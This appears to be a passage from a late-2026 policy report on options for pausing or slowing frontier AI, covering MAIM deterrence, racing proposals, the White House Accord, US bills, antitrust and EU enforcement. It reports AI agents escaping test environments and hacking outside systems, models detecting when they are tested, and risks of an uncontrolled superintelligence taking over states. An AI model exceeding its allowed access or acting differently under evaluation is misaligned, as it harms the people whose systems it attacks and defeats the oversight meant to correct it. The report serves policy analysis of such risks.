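MAIM competes with a voluntary pause but could help enforce a binding one. Hendrycks and Khoja describe its escalation ladders and inspections as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off switches and do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Advocates of a halt have proposed similar threats. In a 2023 article cited by Abecassis, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

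The two camps disagree more about what a state may build before rivals threaten it. MAIM would allow companies to keep improving their models until a project looked likely to upset the balance of power. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Enforcing that line through deterrence would amount to an involuntary pause. Rivals could detect violations more easily and would have longer to respond, but the world would lose some benefits of advanced AI.

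An agreement would also make the threats safer. A state that attacked after inspectors had confirmed a violation would be enforcing a rule its rival had accepted, so the rival would have less reason to see the attack as the start of a war. Under MAIM alone, each state judges the evidence itself. Threats still matter under the institute's draft treaty because it lets either superpower block a finding against itself.

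But MAIM can conflict with the security measures that a pause would need. Delaney says MAIM's supporters might favor weaker protection against foreign hackers, because rivals could then see more and would not have to use missiles. Weak protection also lets a rival steal the model. Hendrycks and colleagues count theft as a form of sabotage, since it can close the gap between two states, but theft leaves both states with a model that might escape control. They also want stronger protection to keep models away from terrorists, and a system that kept terrorists out but let foreign spies in would be hard to build.

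MAIM would also do little to prevent accidents that don't involve a bid for dominance. For example, no rival would have bombed OpenAI to prevent the Hugging Face breach, but a treaty could include safety rules for testing.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

By contrast, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). Katzke and Futerman report that advocates of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive military advantage, consider the race inevitable, and think attempts at cooperation may be dangerously naive.

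US officials have adopted the Manhattan Project comparison more readily than the recommendation. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched that November, also invites the comparison. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), it has more than $5 billion in promised federal funding, and its first 278 projects apply AI to subjects such as nuclear energy and new materials. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission is a program for using AI in science, and it is much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Manhattan Project's cost at 0.4% of US GDP, which would be roughly $120 billion in a $30 trillion economy.

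In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is not evidence of a government project to build a superintelligence.

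Hendrycks and colleagues think that a project of this kind would provoke the attacks that MAIM describes. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily find. Many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. China would have to trust that the United States would neither lose control of its AI nor use it to dominate China. Even a project that stayed under control and produced no decisive weapon could cause a crisis, because China would regard the attempt as a severe escalation.

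American advocates have given China some reason for concern. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the American dominance that followed the Soviet collapse. A rival might decide that a limited attack on data centers is less dangerous than accepting that future.

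Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so an American project could start the race it was meant to win. They also fear that racing states would automate more of their nuclear decisions, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that thought it was falling behind might be the most tempted to do this.

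### Winning first and then slowing down

Some supporters of racing accept that superintelligence could escape control, and want to use a lead over rivals to make it safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies get well ahead, then use part of their lead to work on alignment when AI development became most dangerous. A country with a rival close behind would risk being overtaken if it slowed down to do this.

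Under this plan, only the leader pauses, and it does so late. The plan is appealing because the leader would not have to trust China, and safety researchers could work on the models that matter most. A single government project could also stop more easily than several competing companies, because one decision would be enough.

The risk of losing control weakens the plan in several ways. The lead is only months long, and the leader would have to recognize the right moment to stop while AI was advancing faster than ever. Officials who had spent years telling the public that second place meant defeat might find it hard to give up any of the lead. If the project were secret, a rival could not see that it had slowed down and would still have reason to attack it. As Rendall and colleagues point out, a superintelligence that escaped control might also take control of every state, including the one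 that built it.

Katzke and Futerman treat the three dangers they see in racing (war, loss of control and a takeover by the few people in charge of the AI) as barriers that a country must get past in turn. If, for illustration, a country had a 70% chance of finishing first and an 80% chance of getting past each barrier, its chance of doing all of this would be about 36% (0.7 × 0.8³). Spending longer on safety would improve its odds of keeping control but reduce its chance of finishing first.

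Defenders answer that the alternatives also carry large risks. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States fortifies its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. They argue that their strategy, unlike a slowdown under threat from China, would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, and with it a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

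Delaney compares an American race with a MAIM standoff. The value of racing is the chance of solving alignment in time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates. A successful standoff allows more time, which raises the chance of solving alignment, but the United States has to share the future with China. To illustrate with invented numbers, if an American-led future is worth 100 and a shared one 80, and the extra time raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, then racing is worth 50 and the standoff 56. If nuclear war is worth nothing, the standoff loses its advantage once the risk of nuclear war exceeds about 11%.

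That calculation understates the danger of racing, because it assumes a race carries no risk of nuclear war. It also leaves out a negotiated slowdown, which could provide the same extra time without a standing threat of sabotage. The main reason to leave out a slowdown is doubt that rivals would agree to it or comply.

### Making second place safer

Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to reduce the fear behind both strategies. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy is meant to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American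 progress.

A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to race and less reason to attack. Pursuing resilience would also mean reversing one of MAIM's recommendations, since MAIM depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

Resilience could lower the pressure to race even without a treaty, and a government can start building it alone. However, a country that could withstand a rival's attack might not withstand a superintelligence that had escaped control. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy would also let American capabilities keep growing, so it would make a slowdown easier to accept but would not cause one.

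## What have governments done instead of pausing?

No government had ordered a halt to frontier AI development by early December 2026. The United States has asked companies for early access to their models and for promises about how they test them. Congress has drafted bills that would create stronger powers but has passed none. The European Union has such powers but is only beginning to use them. Most of the American measures are compromises between officials who fear losing control of AI and those more worried about falling behind in developing it.

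### The executive order of June 2026

The race with China dominated President Trump's early AI policy. In January 2025 he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models. His AI plan that July described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House believed that leaving companies alone was the best way to beat China.

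Administration officials spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, and mainly tried to override state safety laws, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. Their tone changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, which had unprecedented hacking ability.

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders. Critics had feared the order would make American AI less competitive, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

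The narrower order that Trump signed on June 2 does not require licensing or approval. It told agencies to design a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to some models. According to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026), the access would last up to 30 days and come before the developer released the model to other trusted partners.

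The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency designates. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, agencies had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for choosing them. The tests measure how good a model is at hacking. A model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at automating AI research could therefore escape review, even though it might be more likely than a strong hacking model to start recursive self-improvement.

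A 30-day wait is also short. METR finds that time horizons double every 3.6 months, about four times as long. The wait delays only the release, so the developer can use the month to train its next model.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). The administration did not publish it. By September, members of Congress and many organizations had demanded the text, and some critics had sued to obtain it. The Center for American Progress, which also demanded publication, calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system".

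The US government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. These interventions are the closest the United States has come to stopping a frontier model, and they show that it can act quickly against a leading company.

Export controls are an awkward legal basis for AI safety because they are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign countries, not to test whether a developer can control its model. Taking a model off the market also leaves the developer free to use it internally. Because the framework is secret, other companies cannot know what would trigger the same restrictions or what they would have to show to get them lifted.

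The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. The administration considered acting against these models, but American technology companies objected. The Center for American Progress points out that American models therefore face more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones do. This serves both concerns poorly, because it handicaps American companies and leaves out the models that nobody can recall. A practical reason for the exemption is that American officials can't delay the release of a model that its developer has already published abroad. They could only restrict how Americans use it.

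### The White House Accord

On September 29, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that companies should have:

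- Internal controls: the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
- Internal checks: a team inside the company confirms that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- External audit: an independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
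- Board oversight: an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer addresses the risk that executives will ignore internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard from the safety teams directly would make the warnings harder to ignore.

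The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

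The text allows both readings. It commits the companies to act without waiting for a law, which fits Sacks's reading, but it also allows that Congress might eventually write the measures into law, which fits Amodei's. Later events somewhat favor Amodei's reading. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A White House deadline puts more pressure on a company than its own promise does, even if the deadline carries no penalty.

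None of the four layers requires a company to stop anything. If an auditor found that a company could not control a model, the accord would require the company to fix the problem but let it keep training in the meantime. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, and the accord specifies none of these.

### Could Congress stop a model, or slow development?

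As of December 4, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table draws on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

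| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What would stop a model | The government finds it dangerous | The developer has not obtained approval to release it | It falls short of government standards, or the Commerce Secretary finds the risk unacceptable |
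| Power to slow development | None directly | None directly | Limits on how fast capabilities or inputs grow |

The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act differ first in who bears the burden of proof. The MONITOR Act bars a model's release until the government approves it, so a cautious or understaffed regulator could cause long delays. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to act to stop a model, so a slow regulator would let dangerous models through.

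Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act suggest what the government might have to show. The July text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to a single incident that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, or did more than $1 billion in damage. Under a June precursor, described in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, if a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it. Going through a court is a useful protection against political abuse, but courts are slow compared with AI agents. The evidence might also be weak, because models now often detect when someone is testing them.

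The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill checks the largest models, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would try to prevent them by banning all training above one-hundredth of that level.

The second difference is between releasing a model and using it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a license for releases would not have applied to it. The SAFE AI Act would address more of the problem because its evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally or externally. But the agents escaped during a test, so whether the Act would have prevented the breach depends on how it treats testing.

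The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would directly limit the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would still have to choose a measure of growth, and the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity shows how hard that is.

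Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect. If METR's trend continued, AI's time horizons would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. The exception is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would be available almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It could be used to stop one reckless project, but not to slow a whole industry because of dangers that might appear in a year or two.

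All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. That is a large change from an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden many state laws. In the summer, Bullock judged that draft to be the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. None of the three bills is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have no formal Republican backers. Trump has resisted new AI rules and could veto any of the bills.

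The companies' own lobbying is mixed. In October, *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, it would have applied only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would have left the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency able to stop a model. A month later Amodei published his five principles, which include speed limits and pacing, so lawmakers have two quite different accounts of what Anthropic supports. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have been asking lawmakers for what it thought they would pass.

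### The antitrust obstacle

AI companies may need a new law before they can agree to slow down together, though each can already slow down on its own. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get worse products. An agreement to delay better AI models closely resembles such a deal, even if its purpose is safety. Anthropic seems aware of the problem. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, it asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing.

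On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

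Both may be right, because they could mean different kinds of work. Companies can usually publish safety research or tighten their own security without an agreement. A shared limit on capabilities is much riskier legally. Public speeches are fairly weak evidence of an illegal agreement, but the next plaintiffs could show the court a signed pacing plan.

Most of the experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption for safety could also protect agreements to keep prices high or new competitors out. Guidance would reassure companies about government prosecution, but customers could still sue.

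A bill from Schiff and Republican Senator Jim Banks would permit a narrower kind of cooperation, letting developers share information about security threats, such as foreign attempts at distillation, and coordinate their responses. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) says the bill includes protection against anticompetitive behavior. It is not designed to let companies agree on how fast to build.

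A legal limit would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the government without having to agree on anything with its rivals. This is one reason the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act matter to companies that say they want to slow down but cannot do so alone.

### Europe's power to restrict models

The European Commission has stronger formal powers than any US regulator. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

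The law may soon face its first test. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers think the law does not cover such testing because it exempts research.

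If those lawyers are right, the Commission could act only once a company offered a model to customers, but the agents in these cases attacked during tests. Even if the Commission banned a company from the European market, the company could still train its next model in the United States. It would lose European customers, though, which gives the Commission some influence over American developers.

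### What voters want

A poll that the AI newsletter Transformer published in the week of December 4 found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, according to Hashim and colleagues. But "slowdown" can mean anything from a month of testing before each release to a worldwide halt, so voters who support one may disagree about the policy. The poll is better evidence that voters would tolerate restraint than that they prefer any of the measures described here.

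Politicians of both parties have started to respond. In articles for the same newsletter, Trahan argues that Democrats cannot wait until the 2028 election to put guardrails in place, while Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran wants safeguards that still let America move fast. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

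### Which measures could become part of a pause?

A pause requires ways to detect danger, check compliance and make developers stop. Some smaller bills in Congress would provide one of these. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The findings could be used to decide when to limit recursive self-improvement, though monitoring alone would not slow development. The government would also no longer have to rely on companies' estimates of how much of their research is done by AI.

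Outside auditors, as in the accord, or resident evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, could check compliance. The evaluators would be more useful because they would work for the government and see models before a company used them internally. An auditor that checks a company's controls once a year might never learn that the company had started a forbidden training run.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power resembles the lowest level of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's "off switch", which would close a single project. A shutdown would work only on models the company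 still controlled, so it could not recall an open-weight model or one that had copied itself elsewhere.

Other measures mainly deal with incidents. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. Liability and European fines would make carelessness more expensive, which might lead a company to slow down. But a careful company could comply with all of these rules and still build more capable models as fast as possible.

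The most direct attempt to slow development comes from a state. On December 8, California Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would take effect on April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its two limits, which resemble ideas that their group, the AI Futures Project, had already proposed:

- A cap on the share of its compute that a company may use for frontier AI research and development.
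- A delay after a model's weights last change, during which the company may not use the model to automate that research.

The limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development, but they advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral.

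The delay would hinder recursive self-improvement in particular, because the newest model could not immediately help build the next one. On METR's trend, a nine-month delay would mean that the models doing the research could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as the newest models could. The cap is weaker than it looks because it limits the share of compute that a company spends on research, not the amount. If the cap halved that share and the company's total compute doubled every nine months, its research compute would be back to its earlier level within nine months and twice that level after eighteen.
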